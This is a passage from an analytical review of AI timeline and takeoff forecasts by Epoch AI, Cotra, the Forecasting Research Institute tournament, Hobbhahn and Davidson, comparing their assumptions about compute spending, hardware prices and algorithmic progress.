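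The choice of a 6-month doubling time is open to question, because a developer would use one of the largest runs to reach the anchors, and Sevilla and colleagues had measured a 10-month doubling time for those runs. But they weren't confident that large-scale models formed a separate group, and among record-setting models, compute had grown as fast after September 2015 as before it.

The choice of trend also matters less than the difference between 6 and 10 months suggests, because a slower trend stays affordable for longer. At bearish prices and a 10-month doubling time, the cost of a run takes 15.5 years to rise from $10 million to $200 billion, and compute grows by 5.6 orders of magnitude. With a 6-month doubling time, the cost reaches $200 billion in 8.3 years, after compute has grown by 5.0 orders of magnitude. Compute then grows by another 1.3 orders of magnitude at the 20-month pace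 before the slower trend reaches the same cost. The slower trend ends up 0.7 orders of magnitude behind, or about four years of growth at the 20-month pace. A forecaster who switches from one era's growth rate to another's without also changing the reversion date will therefore overstate the effect of the switch.

### Blending the two rates

Training compute in the projection does not drop from the fast rate to the slow one overnight. Epoch AI used a weighted geometric mean of the two, with a weight that shifts gradually towards the slow rate:

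- *g* = *F*^(*w*) × *S*^(1 − *w*)
- *S* = √(*M* × *K*)
- *w* = exp(−(*t* − 2022)² / (2 × (*r* − 2022)²))

The symbols mean the following:

- *g* is the growth rate of training compute in year *t*.
- *F* is the fast rate, the growth since 2010, about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year.
- *S* is the slow rate, which stands for Moore's law.
- *M* is the growth rate measured before 2010, and *K* is the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time, 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI averaged the two because *M* alone has wide error bars, while Moore's law is well established.
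- *w* is the weight on the fast rate, between 0 and 1.
- *r* is the reversion date.
- exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

In 2022 the weight is 1, and compute doubles every 6 months. Many years after the reversion date, the weight is close to 0, and compute doubles about every 20 months. When the weight is one half, the doubling time is the geometric mean of the two, about 11 months.

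For each of 10,000 simulated paths, Epoch AI sampled with replacement from the models before and after 2010, re-estimated *M* and *F* from those samples, and drew a reversion date from the combined distribution. The variation between paths therefore reflects uncertainty about both growth rates and the year of the slowdown.

### The projected dates

The table gives the median training compute of the largest run in the simulated paths. The growth column is calculated from the medians.

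| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Interval (FLOP) | Growth since the previous row (orders of magnitude a year) | Anchors passed, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ | | 0 |
| 2030 | 4.7 × 10²⁸ | 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.0 × 10²⁹ | 0.55 | 0 |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10³² | 1.9 × 10²⁹ to 5.1 × 10³⁴ | 0.38 | 1 |
| 2050 | 1.8 × 10³⁵ | 6.0 × 10³¹ to 7.2 × 10³⁸ | 0.28 | 3 |
| 2060 | 1.3 × 10³⁸ | 2.2 × 10³⁴ to 3.1 × 10⁴² | 0.28 | 5 |
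| 2070 | 6.2 × 10⁴⁰ | 6.8 × 10³⁶ to 3.1 × 10⁴⁵ | 0.27 | 5 |
| 2080 | 2.1 × 10⁴³ | 1.1 × 10³⁹ to 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 0.25 | 6 |

The next table shows when the largest run passes the lowest, median and highest anchors. The last column repeats the years from the simplified version of Cotra's path, which includes algorithmic progress. Its middle row uses the medium-horizon anchor because that anchor is close to Epoch AI's median of 2.3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

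| Anchor | Epoch AI's date | 95% interval | Simplified Cotra path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | August 2030 | January 2029 to May 2038 | 2028 |
| Median | August 2046 | June 2039 to July 2060 | 2044 |
| Highest | May 2072 | January 2057 to June 2089 | 2077 |

The interval for the median anchor covers 21 years and extends twice as far after August 2046 as before it. It leaves out uncertainty about the anchor itself, which Cotra considered at least as important.

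Epoch AI seems to have used higher values for some anchors than the medians in Cotra's report. The August 2030 date for passing the lowest anchor implies a value of about 10²⁹ FLOP. Cotra's median is a tenth of that, 10²⁸, and the median path would pass it during 2028. With Cotra's medians, the projection would pass two anchors by 2040 and four by 2050, instead of one and three.

The two forecasts give similar dates for different reasons. On the simplified Cotra path, the largest run in 2050 uses 2.2 × 10³² FLOP, and a thousandfold gain from better algorithms makes that equivalent to 2.2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's projection reaches 1.8 × 10³⁵ FLOP in the same year without any algorithmic gain, using about 800 times more physical computation than the Cotra path.

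### Does the formula produce those numbers?

The printed formula does not match Epoch AI's description of it, and it does not reproduce the table either.

According to the description, the weight equals one half at the reversion date, but the printed formula gives exp(−1/2), or about 0.61, when *t* equals *r*. The weight reaches one half only after 1.18 times as many years, so an 8-year reversion date behaves like one of about 9.4 years. Replacing the 2 in the denominator with 1.44 (one divided by the natural logarithm of 2) would make the weight one half at the reversion date. With an 8-year reversion date, this correction lowers compute in 2050 by about half an order of magnitude, or three years of growth at the slow rate.

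The discrepancy in growth rates after 2050 is larger. By then most paths should be growing at close to the slow rate, about 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, but the published medians grow by 0.25 to 0.28, a doubling time of 13 to 14 months. Uncertainty in the measured rate is too small to explain the gap. The shortest pre-2010 doubling time in Sevilla and colleagues' 95% interval is 17 months, and averaging that with 20 months gives only 0.20 orders of magnitude a year. The late reversion dates don't explain it either, since even an 18-year reversion leaves almost no weight on the fast rate by the 2070s.

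A slow rate of about 0.27 and a reversion date 9.5 years after 2022 come close to reproducing the published table, with every step between rows agreeing to within 0.2 orders of magnitude. The calculation may have mixed natural and base-10 logarithms when averaging *M* and *K*, though this is a guess. That would produce a slow rate of about this size, because a 20-month doubling time is 0.18 per year in base 10 and 0.42 in natural units. Epoch AI released its simulation code in a notebook, but it is unknown whether the code explains the higher growth rate or the 0.61 weight.

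The slow rate has a large effect on the dates. With a fast rate of 0.6, a slow rate of 0.18 and Epoch AI's figure for 2025, the printed formula puts the median anchor in 2059 if growth slows after 8 years, 2050 if it slows after 12 and 2043 if it slows after 18. Epoch AI gave most of the weight to the 8-year scenario, so the formula implies a date in the 2050s, some years later than August 2046.

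### Algorithms and budgets

Epoch AI cautioned that its projection leaves out algorithmic progress, so its dates are too late if better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a transformative model needs. Adding Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress for the medium-horizon anchor to the published path moves the date for the median anchor from 2046 to about 2038.

Epoch AI also called its results projections, not predictions. They show what 70 years of growth would imply if the trend continued. Epoch AI did not offer them as its best guess about future training runs, mainly because Moore's law might break down within a few decades. If it did, compute might take much longer than 20 months to double once budgets grow only as fast as the economy.

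The reversion dates come from a limit on spending, but the projection includes no test of whether anyone could afford the runs that follow. In the bearish scenario, FLOP per dollar grows by 0.08 orders of magnitude a year, while compute continues to grow by 0.18 after the reversion date. To make up the difference, budgets must grow by about 25% a year after they have reached the $200 billion ceiling. Twenty years of that growth would bring the cost of a single run to about $17 trillion. The published medians grow faster still. At the higher figure for FLOP per dollar that Cotra adopted in 2022, the median run would cost about $1 trillion in 2040 and $47 trillion in 2050, the latter being most of that year's US GDP on her assumption of 3% growth.

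In a strict version of the bearish scenario, compute would grow only as fast as cheaper hardware and 3% annual budget growth allow, or about 0.10 orders of magnitude a year. Starting from the projected 2030 run, the largest run would pass the median anchor in about 2089, or in about 2058 with Cotra's thousandfold gain from algorithms.

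## How far do the dates move under other forecasters' spending assumptions?

Cotra and Epoch AI both assumed that developers would raise their training budgets steeply for years. In 2022, a group of forecasters with strong track records expected much slower growth. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, put the forecasters' numbers into Cotra's model without changing her estimate of the compute requirement. The median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090.

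### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The other 89 were experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants worked in teams and argued in writing before settling on their forecasts.

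Three of the questions correspond roughly to inputs in Cotra's model. Participants forecast spending on compute for the largest AI experiment, and the lowest retail price of a given amount of processing speed, at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They also forecast how far the compute needed to match AlexNet would fall by 2024 and 2030. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question, giving five percentiles from the 5th to the 95th.

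Hadshar used the group's median answers as the central case and inferred doubling times from how those medians changed between dates. The aggressive case combines the cheapest plausible hardware with the highest plausible spending and the fastest plausible algorithmic progress, and the conservative case does the reverse. Hadshar treats the two cases as the ends of a 90% interval. Reaching either end requires every input to be off in the same direction, so the true 90% interval is probably narrower.

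| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $70 million | $10 million |
| Doubling time of spending (years) | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Halving time of compute prices (years) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
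| Halving time of the compute requirement (years) | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

If spending doubles every 8.4 years, it grows from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. Even in the aggressive case, it reaches only $1 billion in 2050, 25 years after Cotra's date for the same sum. Together with the price forecast, the median answers imply that training compute doubles about every 33 months. That is slower than the 20-month pace before 2010, so the superforecasters were in effect forecasting an immediate end to the rapid compute growth of the deep-learning era.

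| Inputs | Probability by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The experts' forecasts gave similar results except in their aggressive case, where the probability of transformative AI by 2050 was 51%. This was the only tournament result above Cotra's. Between 14 and 21 experts answered, and only five or six of them worked on AI.

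The superforecasters never endorsed Cotra's model. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, compared with about 35% from the model using their own inputs. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output grows by more than 15%. They gave a 13% chance to artificial general intelligence by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the economy as profoundly. Their answers were not always consistent, since they gave only a 3% chance to the same 15% growth by 2100. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they also thought "advanced AI" was as likely as not by 2060, so their forecasts depend a good deal on which term is used.

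### Which input moves the date?

Hadshar found that the doubling time of spending caused more of the difference than any other input. The halving time of compute prices was also important. The table shows why by changing one input at a time in the simplified version of Cotra's path. It gives the year in which the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, becomes affordable.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Year affordable |
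|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Requirement halves every 1.6 years | 2044 |
| 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar at the start | 2043 |
| Largest run costs $35 million at the start | 2050 |
| Compute prices halve every 4.1 years | 2053 |
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years | 2056 |
| Both spending changes | 2065 |
| All five changes | 2080 |

Together, the changes delay the date by 36 years, more than the total of about 26 years from making each change separately. A smaller starting budget leaves more orders of magnitude to cover, and each one takes longer when spending grows slowly and prices fall slowly.

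The assumed rate of algorithmic progress hardly matters here because Cotra limits how far algorithms can improve. Hadshar also tried a slower rate, multiplying the tournament's halving times by 1.7 to imitate Cotra's own adjustment. The model's results barely changed, because the medium-horizon requirement still reaches the limit around 2047, decades before anyone can afford the training run.

### Present costs against affordable costs

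Forecasters who assumed low spending mostly multiplied the cost of current projects by a modest factor. Those who assumed high spending did roughly what Cotra had done, choosing a sum that a company or government could raise and assuming that spending would climb towards it.

Some forecasters in the low group thought the cost of the largest runs had stayed at around $10 million for years. The group also cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google, and research from DeepMind suggesting that models with more than about 100 billion parameters would run out of text to train on. Others expected better algorithms and cheaper chips to offset growth in model size, or thought developers would build AI from many small parts, so that total spending could rise while each experiment stayed small. One forecaster suspected that researchers had recently been spending to show off.

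One team also used Carey's 2018 limit on how long the trend could last. That limit assumed a doubling time that had already proved wrong, so it gave no reason to expect spending to level off at tens of millions of dollars.

The high group pointed to competition between rich companies, the chance of an international or military megaproject, and the revenue better AI would bring in. A few thought AI might speed up the economy so much that spending would exceed any ceiling.

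Cotra and the tournament's forecasters disagree partly because they were answering different questions. Cotra's later spending figures assume a company that can see a transformative model ahead, while the tournament asked what the largest experiment would cost, whether or not AI turned out to be worth the money. Spending and the compute requirement are linked, because someone who thinks a modest amount of compute is enough for transformative AI should also expect developers to notice its value and spend more. Combining the tournament's spending forecasts with Cotra's requirement ignores this link and probably gives too late a date.

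The hardware forecasts differed partly because the tournament asked for a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra's 2022 revision allowed for the discounts that large buyers get. In one team, five of the eight forecasters also used an outdated Wikipedia table and predicted future prices worse than those already available. Over the longer run, Cotra put more weight on new technologies such as optical computing.

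### Who was closer?

Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost about $50 million to train. By that estimate, the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was already too low before their tournament closed, although $50 million fell inside their range. Cotra's starting value of $1 billion for 2025 was 20 times the highest cost Epoch AI had recorded. She had expected the most expensive run to be unreleased and to cost 2 to 8 times as much as the most expensive published run, which would account for only part of the gap.

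In Hadshar's comparison, Cotra's revised estimate of FLOP per dollar was more accurate than the tournament's. Epoch AI estimated 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for the best chip available, close to Cotra's revised 3.8 × 10¹⁸ and nearly three times the top of the tournament's range. But the result depends on the measure. Epoch AI also used 4 × 10¹⁷ as the price performance that large training runs achieved in practice in 2023, and by that measure Cotra's original figure was about right and the revision was far too high.

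Both sides underestimated the pace of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimated from historical data that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 0.75 years, about twice as fast as the superforecasters expected.

The growth rates will take longer to judge, but the spending forecast already looks poor. On Poleg's estimate, the largest run has already cost roughly what the superforecasters' median implies for 2050. They also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the 38 tournament questions resolved so far, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes on four AI benchmarks, and experts in the field 24.6%. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, though the institute notes that this rule did well partly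 because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities.

Hadshar later published a personal assessment of each input, noting that work for the institute might have biased it. Hadshar sided with Cotra on hardware and spending and with the tournament on algorithms. For spending, Hadshar put the cost of the 2025 training run at $650 million, halfway between Cotra's conservative figure and her best guess, and lengthened Cotra's doubling time to 3 years. Hadshar gave almost no weight to the tournament's long-run spending forecasts because its short-run ones had already proved wrong. With these inputs, the model gives about a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2050, slightly higher than Cotra's own estimate.

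The replies were mostly about whether the exercise mattered. One reader argued that the compute requirement matters more than every other input, and that a more reasonable distribution for it would give a median of about 2030 with everything else unchanged. Hadshar agreed that the requirement mattered more and was more subjective, but said that anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution still has to explain a 40-year difference. Another reply pointed out that the tournament's numbers would also delay the first reader's date, since they include almost no increase in spending.

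That reader was also baffled by how low the forecasts were. Even in the aggressive case, the largest run in 2032 cost about $140 million, roughly a quarter of the value of the computing that Microsoft had promised OpenAI in 2019. Someone else defended the numbers as low but not ridiculous, since the forecasters had finished before ChatGPT came out and before Microsoft's much larger investment. That defence is partly fair, but the 2019 deal was public and the forecasters had three more years of evidence than Cotra did.

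### Hobbhahn's case for changing rates

Cotra and the tournament both ended up with a single number for each growth rate. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Hobbhahn criticized the fixed values for compute prices and algorithmic progress as overconfident and wanted to replace them with probability distributions that change over time.

His argument also applies to spending, though he didn't mention it. Suppose a forecaster thinks Cotra's spending growth and the tournament's are equally likely. On the simplified path, the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable in either 2044 or 2056. Averaging the two growth rates gives 2048, which neither forecast predicts, and hides the 12-year gap between them.

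In his own version of the model, Hobbhahn replaced some of Cotra's inputs with other fixed values and left out the changing distributions. He then widened his personal forecast by hand.

| | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn's version of the model | Hobbhahn's personal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time of the compute requirement (years) | 2 to 3.5 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar (years) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
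| Model's processing speed relative to a brain's | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.6 times |
| 10th percentile | 2032 | 2025 | 2028 |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2041 |
| 75th percentile | 2085 | 2052 | 2058 |

Most of the 16-year shift in the median comes from algorithms, a smaller model and less weight on the genome and evolution anchors. Hobbhahn thought Cotra had missed the gains from software that makes better use of chips, and from AI that helps with AI research. The only change he made that pushed the dates later was to assume slower hardware progress. He withdrew it in December 2023, after finding that chips had improved faster than Moore's law once he counted the low-precision arithmetic that AI training uses. By then his median was 2030 or earlier.

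### A model that draws its growth rates

Epoch AI released the interactive Direct Approach model in May 2023. The model runs many times, each time drawing at random growth rates for spending and algorithmic progress, a ceiling on spending and a compute requirement. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then. Epoch AI based the requirement on scaling laws, the measured relation between training compute and a language model's prediction error. It used them to estimate how much compute a model would need before its scientific writing became hard to tell from an expert's.

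Spending in Epoch AI's model starts at about $60 million in 2023. Epoch AI cites growth of 25.9–151.3% a year for large training runs from 2015 to 2022, but the model's default range, an 80% interval, has never matched this. Until October 2023 it was 34–91% a year, based on the trend for the very largest runs. Epoch AI then decided that the trend for all significant runs was a sounder basis and raised the range to 146–246%. Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time works out to growth of 32% a year, just below the bottom of the older range.

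Epoch AI expressed the ceiling on spending as a share of gross world product, with an 80% interval from 0.0137% to 1.46%. Actual spending approaches the ceiling smoothly:

*I* = *L* × (1 − exp(−*S*/*L*))

Here *S* is what spending would be if it kept growing at the drawn rate, *L* is the ceiling in dollars and *I* is the developer's actual spending. When *S* is a tenth of *L*, the formula lowers spending by only 5%. Actual spending is 63% of the ceiling when *S* equals *L* and 95% when *S* is three times *L*. From then on, actual spending can grow only as fast as the world economy.

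The reversion date therefore varies between simulated runs because of the ceiling, whereas Cotra's slowdown came in 2025 in every case. The table shows when *S* reaches *L*, using the average of the older range and the midpoint of the newer one. It assumes that world output was $117 trillion in 2023 and grows 2.6% a year.

| Ceiling as a share of world output | Ceiling in 2023 | Spending grows 63% a year | Spending grows 196% a year |
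|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0137% | $16 billion | 2035 | 2028 |
| 0.14% (median) | $165 billion | 2040 | 2030 |
| 1.46% | $1.7 trillion | 2045 | 2032 |

A hundredfold difference in the spending ceiling moves the reversion date by about four years at the faster growth rate and by ten at the slower one. The median ceiling is a little lower than Cotra's 1% of US GDP, but spending at the newer growth rate reaches it about 15 years before spending on her path reaches hers.

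The effect is mostly on the late dates. The model's published results, which use the newer growth rates, give a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median is 2029 and the 90th percentile is 2084. If a simulated run doesn't meet its requirement while spending is still growing quickly, reaching it may take decades of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The model also limits how far algorithms can improve.

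Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* repeated the tournament exercise with this model when the model still used the older spending range.

| Inputs | Spending growth a year | Median date | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults at the time | 34% to 91% | 2036 | 70% |
| Experts | 5.7% to 19.5% | 2052 | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% | 2065 | 38% |

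Spending growth was again the largest cause of the difference, but this time algorithmic progress was a close second. The superforecasters' rate of algorithmic progress, 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, was faster than Cotra's but slower than Epoch AI's 0.21 to 0.65.

The default median has since moved seven years earlier, from 2036 to 2029. The new spending range accounts for only some of that change, because Epoch AI also raised its rate for algorithmic progress in October 2023 and corrected other parts of the model over the same period.

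Epoch AI does not present these results as its considered view of when transformative AI will arrive. In the model, spending grows at the sampled rate no matter how useful AI systems become. Epoch AI warns that this kind of extrapolation can overstate the chance of very long timelines compared with models in which investors choose how much to spend.

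## What did the compute-centric takeoff models assume about spending?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, assumed in his 2023 report *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that spending on AI speeds up once AI's economic value is obvious. In his model's central case, spending on the largest training run then grows about 2.6-fold a year for several years and 1.25-fold a year afterwards. AI also takes over part of the research that improves chips and algorithms, so progress accelerates during takeoff. The median takeoff in his simulations lasts about three years.

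Davidson chose those spending rates himself. Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, instead calculates how much a far-sighted planner would invest. The result for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output.

### Davidson's model step by step

Davidson started from Cotra's estimates of the compute requirement. He raised them tenfold because he was forecasting AGI, which he defined as AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a professional. His median requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He added a second, lower requirement for AI that can perform only 20% of those tasks, and simulated the years between meeting the two.

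The simulation, which Epoch AI coded, repeats these steps:

1. Multiply the quality of algorithms, FLOP per dollar and spending on the largest training run. The product is that run's effective compute, with 2020 as the base year.
2. Convert effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In the central case, 10³² FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them.
3. Check whether there are enough chips to run that AI in place of the people who do those tasks. There almost always are.
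4. Calculate what people, AI and machines produce together, in the whole economy and in research on chips and algorithms.
5. Update algorithms, FLOP per dollar and spending, and move on to the next period.

Davidson weighted each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. He counted a task only if AI could do it "readily", meaning that an organisation could profitably adapt its work to the AI within a year. In his model, takeoff runs from when AI could readily automate 20% of tasks, worth about $10 trillion a year, to when it could readily automate all of them. He admitted that 20% was fairly arbitrary, but a few one-off successes such as driverless cars might reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

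### The effective FLOP gap

The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between the two requirements, 10⁴ in the central case. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* estimates it from several comparisons, each using a rough substitute for economic work.

| Comparison | Reasoning | Gap (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | About 2.5 orders of magnitude separate them, and two such improvements might cover the range | 4 to 5 |
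| Language benchmarks | Extrapolated scores pass 90% on the easiest test about 4 orders of magnitude before the hardest, and real work is more varied | about 5 |
| Length of training tasks | Tasks of 10 seconds might be enough for 20% of work, but the rest might need tasks of a month | more than 5 |
| Go | Going from an intermediate amateur to the world's best takes 4 to 9 doublings of training compute | 1 to 3 |
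| Human brain size | A 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points, so a tenfold larger one might add about 110 | about 2 |

Davidson settled on a gap of 4, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The brain and Go figures are probably too low, because AI can be far better at some tasks than at others and so automate the easy ones early. But it is often hard to automate only part of a job. If companies have to wait until AI can do nearly all of it, large-scale automation starts late and the gap is smaller.

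The gap also can't exceed the distance between existing systems and AGI. Davidson estimated that the largest training run of 2022, for Google's language model PaLM, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 12 orders of magnitude below his median requirement for AGI. Someone who thinks AGI needs only 10³⁰ FLOP has to accept a gap of 2 or 3 orders of magnitude.

### The past decade and the decade ahead

In slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson split the past decade's growth into three parts and guessed how each would change during takeoff. The figures are in orders of magnitude per year.

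| Source of growth | Past decade | During takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper compute | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The first two rows add up to 0.6 for the past decade, the deep-learning era's pace of one doubling every 6 months. The total rises by only 30% during takeoff because spending slows while algorithms, with AI's help, improve twice as fast.

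The full model has more detailed rates. Davidson gave them as continuous growth rates, which a forecaster can add together. A continuous rate of 22% multiplies a quantity by *e*^0.22, or 1.25, in a year, and 97% multiplies it by 2.6.

| Input | Before the acceleration | After it |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on compute | | 22% |
| Share of the world's compute in the largest run | rises until 2030, then constant | about 75%, until the share reaches 10% |
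| Spending on chip research | about 5% | 17% |
| FLOP per dollar | doubles about every 3 years | the same at first, then faster |
| Spending on algorithm research | 20% | 25% |
| Quality of algorithms | doubles every 2.5 years | doubles every 2.2 years |

Before the acceleration, Davidson expected the cost of the largest run to rise from about $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030, in line with Cotra, which is a little more than doubling every year. From 2030 the largest run reverts to growing only as fast as the world's supply of compute, unless AI has become valuable enough by then to set off the next rise in spending.

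Davidson called that trigger "wake up", the moment when governments and large companies understand that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy. His summary puts it at 6% of cognitive tasks in the main text and 3% in a footnote. He valued each 1% of tasks at roughly $500 billion a year, so these are about $3 trillion and $1.5 trillion of work. Either way, spending accelerates before takeoff begins at 20%. The earlier trigger gives an earlier date but leaves less room for the training share to grow during takeoff.

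### Where the spending rates came from

After the trigger, Davidson expected the supply of chips to matter more than willingness to pay. To estimate how fast chip production could grow, he looked at industries that had expanded quickly. Revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, grew 14% a year over a decade and 29% a year from 2019 to 2021. Munitions production in the Second World War mostly grew 20% to 45% a year. A chip factory takes 2 to 5 years to build, and if the number of factories doubled in that time, output would grow 14% to 35% a year. From these he derived ranges of 15–30%, 20–30% and 10–25% respectively, and averaged their midpoints to get 22% a year.

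Davidson's model lets world spending on compute keep growing at this rate until it reaches 10% of world output. He judged that one training run could use at most about 10% of the world's compute, for example 30% of all chips for four months. Together, these limits allow a single run to cost 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion. Cotra's cap of 1% of US GDP was less than a quarter of that.

The second part of the growth comes from giving a larger share of the world's chips to one run. Drew Lohn, co-author of the 2022 chip-supply calculation, estimated for Davidson that all the world's discrete graphics chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. Including phones and ordinary computers raised the figure tenfold. Ten per cent of those totals is 1,000 to 10,000 times the compute of the largest run of 2022. Davidson expected the room for growth from this source to shrink to a factor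 of 10 to 100 by 2030.

He based the speed on OpenAI's 2018 figures, which showed training compute growing 300,000-fold in six years, a continuous rate of 210% a year. Subtracting 30% for cheaper compute and 30% for higher world spending left 150% for the share. He lowered this to tenfold every two years, or 110%, because he expected engineers to find it harder to connect ever more chips. But the report's opening summary gives 75%, and the separate summary gives "~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", although a continuous rate of 72% is only a doubling each year. Repeating his subtraction with the 6-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues measured gives 79%, close to the lower figures, though this may be a coincidence.

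The difference has a noticeable effect on spending:

| Growth of the training share | Where the figure appears | Growth in spending on the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | slow case | 2.2-fold a year |
| 75% | summary of the full report | 2.6-fold a year |
| 110% | detailed discussion in the full report | 3.7-fold a year |

The interactive version of the model uses 55% as its default. It also splits the 22% into 19% growth in compute spending as a share of world output and 3% growth in world output itself. If these defaults are ordinary yearly percentages, training spending grows about 1.9-fold a year (1.19 × 1.55 × 1.03), slowing to 1.2-fold once the training share reaches its cap. If they are continuous rates, it grows 2.2-fold a year, slowing to 1.25-fold.

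None of these is much of an acceleration by historical standards. The 97% rate in the central case is 0.42 orders of magnitude a year, below the 0.5 that Davidson's slides give for the past decade. Spending accelerates only compared with the slow growth he assumed after 2030. The training share can grow only another 10 to 100 times, which takes three to six years at 75% a year. After that, spending on the largest run grows at 22%, or about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year.

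### Where the research rates came from

For chips, Davidson compared growth in FLOP per dollar with growth in cumulative spending on semiconductor research. Each doubling of cumulative spending came with about 7 doublings of FLOP per dollar from 1970 to 2008, and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Davidson assumed 5.2 doublings. US defence research spending had grown 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and Nvidia's research budget 19% a year from 2016 to 2021, so he guessed that annual spending on chip research would grow 17% a year after the trigger. FLOP per dollar would then eventually grow 88% a year, doubling every 9 months. But cumulative spending would speed up slowly because it already includes decades of earlier research, and after eight years of faster spending it would be growing only about 10% a year.

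For algorithms, he started from the 16-month halving time that OpenAI had measured on ImageNet. He compared it with growth of about 20% a year in research spending and got 2.5 doublings in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research. He then halved this to 1.25, in line with Cotra's adjustment to the ImageNet figure. With research spending growing 25% a year, algorithms improve by 31% a year, or 0.13 orders of magnitude, a third of the 0.4 in his slides. Keeping the unadjusted 2.5 would move the AGI forecast about three years earlier.

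Davidson described his central rates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". They add up to growth in effective compute of about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the training share is rising and about 0.4 afterwards.

### Why the growth rate sets the length of takeoff

Takeoff lasts as long as it takes effective compute to cross the gap. With a gap of 4 orders of magnitude and no help from AI, the calculation is

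years of takeoff = 4 / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

At 2.5-fold growth a year, close to the pace Davidson's central case settles into, takeoff lasts about 10 years. At 12-fold growth a year, from a fourfold increase in training compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms, it lasts a little under 4. At Cotra's rates it would last 11 years, or 15 if spending on the largest run had already reached her cap. A forecaster who extends the deep-learning era's pace through takeoff therefore gets both an earlier date and a much shorter takeoff.

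The two effects can also work against each other, because rapid growth in spending before takeoff brings its start forward but leaves less room for the training share to rise during takeoff. If the share can still rise tenfold when takeoff starts, that rise covers one of the four orders of magnitude, and the other three take 7.5 years at 0.4 a year. If the share can't rise any further, takeoff lasts 10 years. If it can still rise a hundredfold, takeoff lasts about 5.5 years.

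In Davidson's analysis, the fastest takeoffs happen when a single developer buys most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia, increases the largest training run a hundredfold and crosses a small gap almost at once. Doing very large runs early, while AI is still weak, would rule this out. He did not recommend it, because large runs might also make people notice AI's value sooner and bring AGI forward by many years.

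### What automation adds

If AI automates a share *x* of all tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). Output rises further if AI workers far outnumber the people they replace, but the tasks still done by people limit the gain. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, the factor is at most 1/(1 − *x*)³.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain in output | Largest gain in output |
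|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

The same formula applies to research. Davidson assumed that research on chips and algorithms is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI might already do 40% of it when takeoff begins. He also assumed that some work needs machines, which neither people nor AI can replace. He guessed that unlimited AI with no additional machines would raise world output only about sixfold but would make chip research about a hundred times more productive.

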